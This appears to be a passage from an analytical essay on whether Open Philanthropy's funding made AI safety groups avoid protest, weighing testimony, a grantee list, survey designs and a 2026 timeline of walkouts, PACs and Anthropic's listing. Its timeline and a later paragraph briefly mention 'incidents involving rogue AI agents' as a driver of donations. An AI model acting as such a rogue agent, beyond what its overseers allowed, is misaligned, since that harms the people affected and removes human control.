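In the same guidance, Open Philanthropy admits that potential grantees often fear losing money if they criticize the funder. It also admits that grantees occasionally respond to a casual suggestion with a major proposal to carry it out, even when they have good reasons to think it is a bad idea. If a casual suggestion can have that effect, a casual remark against demonstrations could probably stop a grantee from holding one. This admission deserves more weight than an accusation by a former grantee because it reflects badly on Open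 Philanthropy itself. But the guidance covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes and does not estimate how often such distortions happen.

### The allegation about policymakers

Another commenter replied to Habryka that they had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. The commenter believed the funder considered the people involved too inexperienced and the potential harm too great. They also said that people near the funder were expected to check with others before acting, and that doing something drew more criticism than doing nothing.

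The commenter claimed to have witnessed these efforts to restrain people, which is better evidence than hearsay, but did not say who was involved, when it happened, or whether the commenter had ever held or sought a grant. The commenter conceded that many of the would-be messengers lacked policy experience, that some of the gatekeeping might have prevented harm, and that the blocking had become less severe. The commenter guessed that it had eased because either Open Philanthropy had come to value advocacy more or advocates had found money elsewhere.

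The commenter also suspected that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk would not have appeared if its organizer had been closer to Open Philanthropy. But a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that colleagues had been excited about the statement and had spent a lot of time finding more people to sign it before its release. Both may be right, since Open Philanthropy could have helped with a statement that nobody in its own circle would have started.

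The staff member's account also suggests how the two sides could describe the same conversation differently. He said that people, including some who held no grant, often asked Open Philanthropy what it thought of something they planned to do, and that staff told them if it seemed counterproductive. Staff see this as advice, but a recent graduate who hopes to apply for a grant next year may hear a veto. To tell whether ignoring the advice hurt people's chances of a grant, an investigator would need to compare those who ignored it with people with similar records who followed it. If both groups received grants at the same rate, the pressure was mostly imagined, although it could still have changed what people did.

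### Elmore on the refusal to fund PauseAI US

In late 2024, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, urged Effective Altruism Forum users to choose it in a vote on which charities should share a pot of donations. She added that Open Philanthropy would not fund it "for political reasons". In another comment she said that Open Philanthropy had given her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win.

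She was speaking about her own organization, so she knew first-hand that PauseAI US had no grant from Open Philanthropy. Her statement is much weaker evidence of the reason, because she quoted no letter or conversation. "Political reasons" could mean that the funder disliked protest, wanted to protect Anthropic, avoided groups that lobby, or feared that the group would embarrass Moskovitz. The first two would directly support the channeling hypothesis. Avoiding groups that lobby could be a legal precaution, and the fear of embarrassment would apply equally to a quiet group with a controversial director.

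She also had something to gain from the claim. In the same appeal, she presented PauseAI US's independence from Open Philanthropy and AI companies as an attraction, and argued that a small group excluded from the usual funding sources would benefit most from donations. Her account could still be true, since a group that really had been refused for political reasons would have made the same appeal.

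Whatever the reason for the refusal, Elmore did not censor herself; she kept demonstrating and found other donors. Her case is relevant to selective growth because PauseAI US might have grown faster with a large grant. It may also have contributed to anticipation among other people. A would-be founder who reads Elmore's claim that Open Philanthropy rejects protest groups for political reasons may decide not to start one, even if the claim is wrong. Habryka's warnings could have discouraged people in the same way.

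### First-hand accounts of fear

A few people have described their own nervousness about funders. In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, written a few months after the collapse of FTX, Ozzie Gooen said that funders still made him "very nervous", even though he had done some grantmaking himself and knew many of them personally. He wrote that there were so few funders, with such similar opinions, that upsetting one could feel like being banned for life from senior jobs in effective altruism. He thought the people best placed to criticize the movement mostly kept quiet, and that the loudest critics tended to have less to lose.

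Gooen described a feeling and did not report withdrawing or softening anything. He was writing about criticism of funders and of other organizations in the movement. Someone afraid to criticize Open Philanthropy may still be willing to criticize OpenAI, and may even do so more loudly because it carries less risk.

In response to his post, a philosopher who had often criticized parts of effective altruism said that doing so was stressful every time, and that many people who doubted the movement's focus on the distant future had concluded that it was not smart to say so. The critic who writes the blog Ineffective Altruism reported the opposite experience, saying that effective altruists read the blog closely, regularly invited the critic to speak, and tolerated criticism better than other intellectual communities the critic knew. But this critic had chosen to speak publicly and could not know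 how many others had kept quiet.

The most detailed first-hand account comes from the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published a critique of the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) at the end of 2021. They wrote that they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over the paper. Part of the argument over it was about whether funders would turn against them and the institutions they worked with. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing central figures could cost people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, and some reviewers had tried to stop publication for that reason. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

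A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had heard many private conversations among leaders and large funders, considered the scholars' concerns unwarranted. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, apologized for what the two had gone through and offered to fund more critical work. Even if the fear was mistaken, senior academics acted on it. But the dispute was over academic ideas, and the scholars published in the end, so the case is clearer evidence of pressure than of successful self-censorship.

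Much of the remaining testimony is second-hand. In *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* (2023), forum user RobertM wrote that he kept hearing of people who held back criticism for fear of annoying a funder. This surprised him, and he wondered whether he was wrongly assuming that others were in a position like his. Such reports are hard to count because, in a small field, five people may each have heard about the same frightened researcher, and a reader could mistake their five comments for five cases.

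### Muehlhauser's list of critics

Open Philanthropy's best counter-evidence is a list of examples of its staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies. In November 2024 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, defended its AI grants and said that several grantees regularly criticized these companies. Some readers doubted this, so he followed up with the list, which a colleague had collected.

Of the 32 links on the list, 29 lead to posts on the social network X, from 18 accounts. The other three are a critique of Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models, a safety report card on AI companies for which several grantees were graders, and an open letter, signed by several grantees, on the right of AI companies' employees to warn the public.

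Habryka asked whether two people on the list, Kelsey Piper and Eric Neyman, were really grantees. Piper was a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Muehlhauser's colleague found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, so Piper and her colleague Sigal Samuel should not have been on the list. Muehlhauser offered a similar post by a grantee instead. Neyman was at the Alignment Research Center, which had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and might do so again. Without the two journalists, the original list has 27 posts from 16 accounts.

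This refutes the claim that nobody who takes Open Philanthropy's money dares to criticize an AI company. One of the 16 is Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI and wrote six of the posts. Habryka had said that FAR.AI, a grantee, was unhappy with Open Philanthropy's pressure to spend more effort on training newcomers and less on research. If he was right, a funder can pressure a group on one subject while its leader speaks freely on another.

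The list cannot show how common such criticism is, because Muehlhauser's colleague gathered whatever examples were easy to find. Suppose Open Philanthropy funds 400 people who all want to criticize an AI company, but 300 keep quiet to protect their grants. A colleague who spends an afternoon searching finds 16 of the 100 who speak. Now suppose nobody is afraid, but only 100 of the 400 have anything critical to say. The same search also finds 16, so the list would be the same length whether three-quarters of the grantees were censoring themselves or none were.

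A proper sample would draw names at random from a list of all grantees. The investigator would then search each person's public statements over the same period, and do the same for people outside the funder's reach who hold similar views about AI. If 25 percent of the grantees had criticized an AI company and 50 percent of the others had, the difference would need explaining.

Of the 29 posts on X, 22 date from two short periods in 2024, according to the timestamps encoded in their links. Thirteen appeared between mid-May and early June, when OpenAI was in trouble over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing it. Nine appeared around the end of September, amid reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. The clustering is not suspicious, since people naturally comment on the news, but it means that the list mostly covers weeks when criticizing OpenAI was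 easy. Habryka had already said that grantees could safely criticize OpenAI. A harder test would count grantees who told Anthropic to stop developing larger models.

The list is good evidence about freedom of speech, but it is weak evidence about tactics, because a critical post is not an outside tactic in the sense that matters most here. A researcher can complain about OpenAI on X every week without ever joining a demonstration or helping to organize a campaign.

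### Who speaks and who stays silent

Public testimony makes self-censorship look rarer than it is, because people who censor themselves to keep a grant have the same reason to keep quiet about it. But it may also make political refusals look more common than they are, because people who were refused a grant often don't know why, and blaming the funder's politics is more comfortable than blaming a weak proposal.

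Suppose that 100 people hold grants and another 50 have been refused. Thirty of the grantees have softened a public statement to protect their funding, but only one says so. Twenty of the refused applicants publicly blame the funder's politics, and 5 of them are right. So 20 of the 21 public accusations come from refused applicants. A reader who dismisses those 20 as resentment will conclude that there is hardly any problem. A reader who believes them all will overestimate political refusals by a factor of four, and will still miss 29 of the 30 grantees who softened what they said.

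It would also be a mistake to discount everyone who was refused funding, because they are freer to talk. Elmore could accuse Open Philanthropy of protecting Anthropic partly because she had no grant for it to cancel. Current grantees who praise the funder also have an interest, as does Muehlhauser. The most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interest, such as Open Philanthropy's admission that it can distort grantees' work, or the former Center for AI Policy staff member's later decision to put more blame on the group's own failings.

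### A list experiment

An anonymous survey would reach some of the people who stay silent, but many respondents might still worry that a funder could identify them. Open Philanthropy has periodically sent its grantees a survey that allows or requires anonymity, and the grantees know that Open Philanthropy reads the answers. In a field this small, an answer that mentions a group's size, city and subject can identify its author.

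A list experiment gives better protection because nobody has to admit to anything in particular. The investigator divides respondents at random into two halves. The first half sees four harmless statements:

- I traveled abroad for work last year.
- I spoke to a journalist last year.
- I have changed jobs in the past three years.
- I have taught a university course.

The second half of respondents sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "I softened a public statement to protect funding." Everyone reports only how many statements are true, so someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two.

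If the first half averages 1.9 and the second half averages 2.2, the extra 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, because random assignment means the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both halves. So about 30 percent of the second half have softened a public statement to protect funding. If only 10 percent of a similar group admit it when asked directly, that suggests about two-thirds of those who have done it conceal it.

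This protection makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the answers in each half have a standard deviation of 1, 100 people in each half give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so an estimate of 30 percent would be compatible with anything from 2 to 58 percent. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 770 people in each half. Split in half, the 107 responses to the 2022 survey on goals in AI governance would give a margin of about 38 points.

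The investigator can make the estimate more precise by choosing harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person, so that most people's totals are similar. If this cuts the standard deviation of the totals to 0.6, the margin of error with 100 people in each half falls to about 17 points. Choosing statements this way also makes it unlikely that all four harmless statements are true of anyone, which matters because an answer of "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of that person. The investigator can also write two lists and add the sensitive statement to the first list for one half and to the second list for the other. Everyone then contributes to both comparisons, and the average of the two estimates is more precise.

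The result would also need a comparison. Thirty percent might be normal for charities in general, and some respondents may have softened a statement to please small donors who dislike alarming language. If the figure were 40 percent among people who depend heavily on Good Ventures and 15 percent among those who do not, its money would be a more likely cause. But estimating that difference as precisely as the overall figure would take roughly four times as many respondents, probably more than the field can supply. The sensitive statement also misses people who never wrote the bold version and those who gave up and left.

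Surveys should ask grantees what they did separately from what they think funders want. Many American nonprofit executives wrongly thought that government funding ruled out lobbying, yet Chaves and colleagues found no sign that government funding made charities less politically active. Similarly, if a survey asked AI safety staff only whether their funders disliked protest, many might say yes even if that belief had changed nobody's plans.

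### Drafts and former staff

Drafts are more reliable evidence than memories. Many groups write in shared online documents that record who changed which words and when. An investigator could ask groups for the first full draft and the published version of their main public statements, then remove names and dates. Coders who don't know which version came first could then score both for bluntness about extinction, using the earlier scale from 0 to 3.

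Most drafts become milder in ordinary editing, as editors cut exaggerations and lawyers cut risky claims. The test therefore has to compare groups that depend on one funder with groups that do not. Suppose the average score falls from 1.8 in the draft to 1.3 in print at the dependent groups, and from 1.8 to 1.6 at the others. Ordinary editing could explain a drop of 0.2, which leaves 0.3 that might be due to dependence. Margin comments may settle individual cases, because a note such as "our funder will hate this" is much better evidence of self-censorship than a deletion alone.

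Cremer and Kemp's critique would be a good place to try this, because they published the 28th version after more than 20 people had reviewed it. The earlier versions could show whether passages about funders became gentler, and whether the reviewers who asked for the changes cited funding as the reason. But groups that agree to share their drafts probably have the least to hide, so the results would tend to understate the problem.

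Former staff can explain what the documents leave out. People who have moved to another field no longer need the funder's goodwill, though some may have signed confidentiality agreements and others may bear a grudge. The investigator should choose interviewees at random from old staff lists instead of waiting for volunteers, and include people who left on good terms. Asking "Did funders censor you?" invites a speech, so it is better to ask about a particular statement or canceled event, including who objected, what they said and what happened next, before mentioning money.

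Former grantmakers would be just as valuable, because they could say whether colleagues ever marked a group down for holding a demonstration and whether they advised applicants to avoid one. If a former grantmaker and a former grantee separately describe the same conversation, and an email from the time supports them, that would be stronger evidence than any public accusation so far.

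## Advocacy before and after changes in funding

It is easier to establish when a group received money and when its tactics changed than why it softened a statement. If grants alter what groups do in public, their tactics should change after their funding does. Economists have tested this idea on a large scale using corporate donations to American nonprofits.

### What nonprofits did after a company's donation

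Before finalizing a regulation, a US federal agency usually has to publish a draft and let anyone comment on it. Officials may take a company's objections more seriously if a nonprofit with no obvious stake raises similar ones. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from large companies' foundations. The data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

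In any one year, a company and a nonprofit had, on average, a 0.175 percent chance of commenting on the same rule. Adjusting only for the year, pairs linked by a donation in that year or the one before were 1.167 percentage points more likely to do so. Much of this gap arose because companies tend to give to nonprofits that work on the same issues. A drug company, for example, tends to support health charities, and both tend to comment on health rules. Comparing each pair with itself, in years with and without a recent donation, reduced the gap to 0.133 points, which is still a 76 percent increase on the average chance. The increase fell to 46 percent after also adjusting for how active each company and each nonprofit was in each year.

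The timing also suggested that donations led to the joint commenting. Joint commenting by a company and a nonprofit rose sharply after the company's first donation to the nonprofit. Under the strictest adjustments, it was not linked to donations made the following year, as it probably would have been if the two had simply been growing closer.

Nonprofits' comments were also slightly closer in wording to a company's after a recent donation from it. The difference was 4.7 percent of a standard deviation, or 6.1 percent when the researchers compared the same nonprofit and company with and without a recent donation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 6.1 percent would move a typical pair from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile for similarity. The 6.1 percent estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, so the evidence that money changed what nonprofits said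 is weaker than the evidence that it changed whether they commented.

Bertrand and colleagues give two possible explanations, which resemble conversion and selective growth. Some nonprofits may change their message for money. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and later called the evidence "unclear". Or a company may fund a nonprofit that already agrees with it just when a rule is proposed, so that the nonprofit can afford to comment. They doubt that companies could target their gifts that precisely, but do not rule it out.

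AI safety has far too few groups for a study of this size, and Good Ventures does not face the same commercial pressure as a company that wants a regulation weakened. Commenting on a draft rule is also an inside tactic. But the study shows how large an error can result from simply comparing funded and unfunded groups. That comparison would have made the link between donations and joint commenting look almost nine times as strong.

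### A timeline for AI safety

The table keeps outside events in a separate column, because they can change tactics and funding at the same time.

| Date | Funding | Tactics | Outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Open Philanthropy starts its AI program | Research and advice, almost no protest | Press coverage of long-term AI risks |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses, ending its Future Fund | No protest groups yet | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
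| 2023 | No comparable change | Pause letter in March; PauseAI and ControlAI start | Public concern about AI grows |
| 2024–25 | Good Ventures leaves some areas in 2024 and reopens a few in October 2025 | PauseAI US and Stop AI start; MIRI turns toward policy and communications | AI models improve quickly |
| June–August 2026 | Guardrails Alliance starts with $5 million; Public First Action announces a $15 million project | Irreplaceable launches; students occupy an OpenAI office | Incidents involving rogue AI agents |
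| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving is seeking founders for new AI safety projects | AI company staff call for a slowdown | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| October 2026 | AI safety election spending reaches $48 million | Walkout in 50 cities and campuses | Midterm election campaign |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares | Too early to judge | Midterm elections |

Tactics did not visibly change when Open Philanthropy's program began, because the field already avoided mass campaigns for reasons that MIRI had set out in 2013. The norms explanation predicts this, but it is also consistent with sincere strategic judgment. Supporters of the channeling hypothesis can still argue that the grants prevented a later change, but that claim can't be tested with the events of 2015 and 2016.

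The collapse of FTX looks like a more promising test, but ChatGPT came out in the same month and gave everyone in the field a new reason to speak up. FTX's Future Fund had been a second large source of money, and its end left the field more reliant on Good Ventures. If concentrated funding makes a field less outspoken, public advocacy on AI safety should have declined in 2023. Instead, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter and the first protest groups formed. This increase in advocacy shows only that losing a funder did not outweigh everything else that happened.

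The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter about two years after Buterin's gift to the institute and four months after ChatGPT's release. The gift alone was evidently not enough to produce the letter, though it may have made the institute readier to publish one when the public started paying attention. Funding is a weaker explanation for PauseAI, which spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. PauseAI started within months of ChatGPT's release, and there is no sign that its founder had been waiting for a sympathetic funder. This is evidence against anticipation being the main obstacle to protest, at least for people outside the field's usual circles.

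### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and, by default, not to enter new causes for a while. It still expected to increase its grants in most of the fields it already supported. One area it would not fund was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Open Philanthropy also warned that it would set a higher bar for grants that needed much of Good Ventures' limited time and attention.

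The funder's withdrawal from whole subjects resembles a useful natural experiment, since nobody has suggested that it was meant to punish demonstrators. Habryka attributes it to concerns about reputation. But most of the groups that lost money probably wouldn't have protested at OpenAI anyway. Lightcone, the best-known AI safety organization among them, runs a discussion site, so its behavior after the cut provides little evidence about how funding affects protest.

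The effect on groups that kept their grants would be more informative. If anticipation matters, they should have become more careful in 2024, after seeing that Good Ventures would drop a subject regardless of the quality of the work. If they were moderate by conviction or habit, they had no reason to change. Nobody has coded their statements from before and after the announcement, although archived websites would make this fairly easy.

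In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its policy and became willing to consider, case by case, work on digital minds again and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy projects. If groups working on these subjects grew more cautious in 2024 and less cautious after October 2025, a steady trend could not explain both changes. An investigator would still need to know who received money. In July 2026, Public First Action announced an effort to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The announcement came nine months after Good Ventures changed its policy, but there is no evidence that Good Ventures paid for the project.

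### The wave of 2026

The protests and political spending of 2026 began before that year's most famous warning from inside an AI company. In June, tech workers and unions launched the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with $5 million to counter the much larger sums behind candidates friendly to the AI industry, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on August 10 before being removed. Irreplaceable, an organization that wants federal laws on AI, also started in August.

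Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. On September 10, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reprints these statements with their dates.

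Nothing suggests that a change in funding prompted these statements. Coxon had just given up his job, but Hubinger, Gao and Amodei still worked for the companies they were worried about, and Anthropic's staff had not yet been able to sell shares on the stock market. Their statements are therefore evidence that career worries and owning shares do not always stop people from speaking out. They are also consistent with a norm that weakens quickly once a respected insider breaks it. But company employees are not grantees, and a blunt post on social media is a much smaller step than organizing a march.

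The October 20 walkout was an outside tactic. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* reports that people took part in 50 US cities and college campuses to demand a pause in AI development. The event may have been smaller than the number of places suggests, since only about two dozen protesters gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Some of their signs were about data centers' water use, so counting everyone present as part of the AI safety movement would exaggerate its growth.

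Most of the organizers also came from outside the field. According to KQED, Irreplaceable's founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners for the walkout, including the Women's March, Public Citizen and National Nurses United, and only a few began as AI groups. This is consistent with each explanation. Funders may have discouraged AI safety groups from organizing such an event, or the newcomers may never have learned the field's caution. The newcomers may also have judged the tactic differently because they care about jobs and electricity bills as well as extinction. In any case, people could organize a national protest about AI without the field's main patron.

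Election spending grew at about the same time. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October. The Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million, more than twice its starting sum. The crypto investor Jacob Eliosoff said he began giving after seeing Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by tech executives and investors, raise money and promote candidates. In his case, industry money came first, then safety money, then campaigning. The three explanations for the field's past caution do not include opponents' spending, but it is an obvious reason for donors to change their minds.

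Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by then the opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised nothing in the previous quarter, while another safety PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. They attribute the reversal partly to recent incidents involving rogue AI and partly to money from AI company employees. The incidents could have increased both donations and protests without either causing the other.

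Political money is also hard to place in the timeline, because a gift to a super PAC is funding but the advertising it buys is a tactic. If an investigator records the same $4 million in both the funding and tactics columns, the two will appear to rise together no matter what caused either. The investigator can avoid this by dating the gift and the advertisement separately, and by counting as new funding only money that reaches a group from outside.

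### Whether protest came before the money

Street protest mostly grew before large new donations reached it. In late November 2026, after the walkout, Vael Gates wrote that grassroots groups had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), Gates urged donors to act within weeks. Gates founded Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partners, and so is sympathetic to these groups, but PauseAI's small budget supports the claim. Election campaigning, by contrast, grew along with the money that paid for it.

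The channeling hypothesis could still be true even though protest came first. Gates argues that groups short of money become too cautious to attempt ambitious projects, so the same groups might have protested earlier or in greater numbers with better funding. But the sequence does show that protest could happen without a large patron once the public was worried. It also makes AI safety more like the history that Jenkins and Eckert studied, in which foundation funding followed protest. By 2027 there will be far more AI protest groups for a funder to convert than there were in 2016.

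The groups that took up public advocacy first fit the channeling hypothesis better. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI were campaigning in 2023, and MIRI turned toward public communication in 2024. None of them is known to have depended on Good Ventures at the time. Epoch AI and the Horizon Institute, which receive money through Coefficient Giving, have kept to the work they started with, so it is unsurprising that they have not campaigned. A fair comparison would need groups that depend on Good Ventures and could plausibly have campaigned, such as policy advocates with a public following.

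Staff at a dependent group may also act on their own. Curi names Aryan Bhatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, among the donors to the 2026 races. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. As a charity, Redwood may not support candidates, so its staff can do so only with their own money. A study that codes only what organizations do would miss this activity.

A comparison of when groups started campaigning has to include those that haven't started. For example, if two of ten dependent groups and eight of ten independent groups start campaigning 24 months after ChatGPT's release, and the rest never do, the average delay among groups that started is 24 months for both kinds. That suggests no difference, even though four times as many independent groups campaigned.

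### Difference-in-differences

Comparing a group whose funding changed with groups whose funding stayed the same is an example of what economists call difference-in-differences. The method works the same way with whole sets of groups, but more can go wrong.

Suppose new donors replace much of Good Ventures' money at some dependent groups. Confrontational statements rise from 10 to 25 percent of what these groups publish. Over the same period, the share rises from 40 to 50 percent at groups whose funding did not change. The dependent groups' increase is 15 points and the others' is 10, so the estimated effect of the change in funding is 5 points.

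The estimate is valid only if both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount without the new donors. Nobody can observe that, but earlier years provide some evidence. Suppose confrontational statements had risen by 7 points at the dependent groups and by 4 points at the others in the previous period. The dependent groups were then already catching up by 3 points per period. If that continued, only 2 of the estimated 5 points could be attributed to the new donors.

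The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in points or proportions. The other groups' share rose by 10 points, which was an increase of a quarter. If news events raise every group's share of confrontational statements by a quarter, the dependent groups' share would have risen from 10 percent to 12.5 percent without new donors, and the estimate becomes 12.5 points instead of 5. An investigator should choose between the two measures before seeing the results, preferably by checking under which one the two sets of groups moved together in the past.

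Closures can raise the confrontational share of advocacy even if no group changes its tactics. If two of 20 dependent groups are always confrontational, 18 never are, and all publish equally often, the confrontational share of their publications is 10 percent. If 12 of the non-confrontational groups then shut down, the share rises to 25 percent among the remaining eight. This would be a real change in the field, but through selection rather than conversion. Reporting one result for groups that existed throughout and another for the whole field would separate the two.

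The comparison groups must also be unaffected by the new money. If a dependent group starts campaigning and PauseAI leaves some of that work to it, PauseAI's statements will become milder and the estimate will be too large. If PauseAI instead becomes bolder to stand out, the estimate will be too small. In a field this size, an estimate of 5 points could also easily be due to chance. With 20 groups on each side, and changes that typically vary by 15 points from group to group, the margin of error is about 9 points either way.

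This method cannot easily separate the effect of losing FTX's money from the effect of ChatGPT's release. An investigator could compare groups that lost Future Fund money with groups that had none, since both were active when ChatGPT was released. But the release would cancel out of the comparison only if it affected both equally. Suppose it raised confrontational statements by 20 points at groups that address the public and by 5 points at technical research groups. If 60 percent of the Future Fund's grantees and 20 percent of the other groups addressed the public, and the rest did technical research, the average increases would be 14 and 8 points respectively. The investigator would then attribute the 6-point difference to the loss of FTX's money, even if that loss had no effect.

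Groups with known ties to FTX may also have avoided attention after the scandal to protect their reputations, which would push the result in the opposite direction by an unknown amount. Monthly data would not help much, since FTX failed less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out and most groups take longer than that to plan a campaign.

### The test that Anthropic's donors offer

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should provide a better opportunity. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. That date depends on restrictions on the shares, not on anything a protest group has done. Even a small part of the money could greatly increase protest groups' funding. If employees gave $500 million to AI safety in a year and 0.1 percent went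 to protest groups, those groups would receive $500,000, almost as much as PauseAI spent in three years.

*Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that Anthropic had already recorded a large non-cash expense for charitable giving before the listing, so spring 2027 probably marks a steep increase in gifts rather than the first ones. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the company offered early hires a three-to-one match, so an early hire who gives $1 million in shares can direct $4 million to charity. The match gives extra weight to the preferences of the company's first employees, some of whom have close ties to effective altruism.

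Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which will not use them for lobbying or political giving. An investigator should keep this fund separate from employees' personal gifts, because a company is unlikely to pay people to picket its own offices, but a worried or departing employee might.

The channeling hypothesis predicts that groups will become more confrontational if money from new donors who tolerate protest replaces money from Good Ventures. In that case it also predicts new protest groups, some of them started by people who had been waiting for a sympathetic funder. If the new donors dislike confrontation, protest groups that take their money should become milder, particularly in what they say about Anthropic. Because the hypothesis allows for both outcomes, it can be tested only if somebody records the donors' preferences first. Researchers could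 survey employees anonymously before the spring about what share of their giving they would offer to protest, lobbying and research.

If moderation was a sincere judgment, tactics should depend more on new evidence about AI and politics than on when the shares become available. A dangerous incident or a failed bill in Congress should change the tactics of dependent and independent groups with similar beliefs by about the same amount. Dependent groups that receive new money should mostly do more of what they already did. This explanation would be hard to defend if several of them started campaigns within months of finding other donors and nothing else important had changed.

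If the norms explanation is right, advocacy should change little at first, because many of the donors share the field's habits and will fund people they know. Charity law will also affect which groups receive money. Employees can give through donor-advised funds, which seldom support 501(c)(4) groups, so PauseAI US could receive such money more easily than a group set up mainly to lobby. An employee who can sell $5 million in shares also has less need to worry about finding another job. If more employees speak out or join marches after the spring, the cause could therefore be their own financial independence and not any grant. Comparing employees who left before they could sell with those who left afterward would help to distinguish these two causes.

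Where employees send their money also matters. Pollard reports that Alexander Berger thinks Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but doesn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. Employee donations through Coefficient Giving would change who provides the money but not who chooses the grants, while direct donations would change both. If tactics change only at groups with direct donors, the grantmakers' backgrounds and strategy would explain the field's past caution better than Moskovitz's wishes or investments would.

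An investigator has to start recording now, because people are already preparing for the money. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, an antipoverty charity, has arranged to supply many more mobile phones to the people it helps because it hopes for a boom in donations. AI safety groups may be hiring or planning campaigns for the same reason. If so, statements from early 2027 would be a poor baseline. Statements from before Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 would be safer, with earlier years to show the trend.

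The most urgent task is to list every group that exists before the spring, including volunteer groups with no income and founders who have only a plan. For each, the investigator should record the share of income from each funder, the end date of its main grants, and its scores for form, demand and bluntness. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is one dated record of public positions. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed it in March 2026, alongside labor and religious organizations.

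Groups may also become more vocal in 2027 because they had already announced plans to do so. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for building a base of supporters in 2026, forming a coalition in 2027, pressing every politician for a position in 2028, and pushing a new president and Congress to act in 2029. If its campaign grows on that schedule, only growth beyond the plan should be attributed to employees' donations. The investigator should also save applications to funders, particularly rejected ones, because they show what applicants wanted to do before new donors appeared.

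A market crash could ruin the test because it would shrink donations and might also make the public less afraid of AI, so protest could fade for either reason. Chen asks how likely it is that leading AI companies' value or revenue will fall by something like 80 percent within two years. One commenter on his questions quoted an estimate of 10 percent from Claude but would have guessed higher. Monthly records of share prices, donations and news coverage would help show whether donations or public fear fell first.

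Finally, the investigator should publish the list of dependent groups, the scoring rules and each explanation's predictions before the shares become available. Otherwise, the investigator could too easily decide afterward that a group that became bolder had been dependent all along, or that the donors who paid for a march had always been tolerant.
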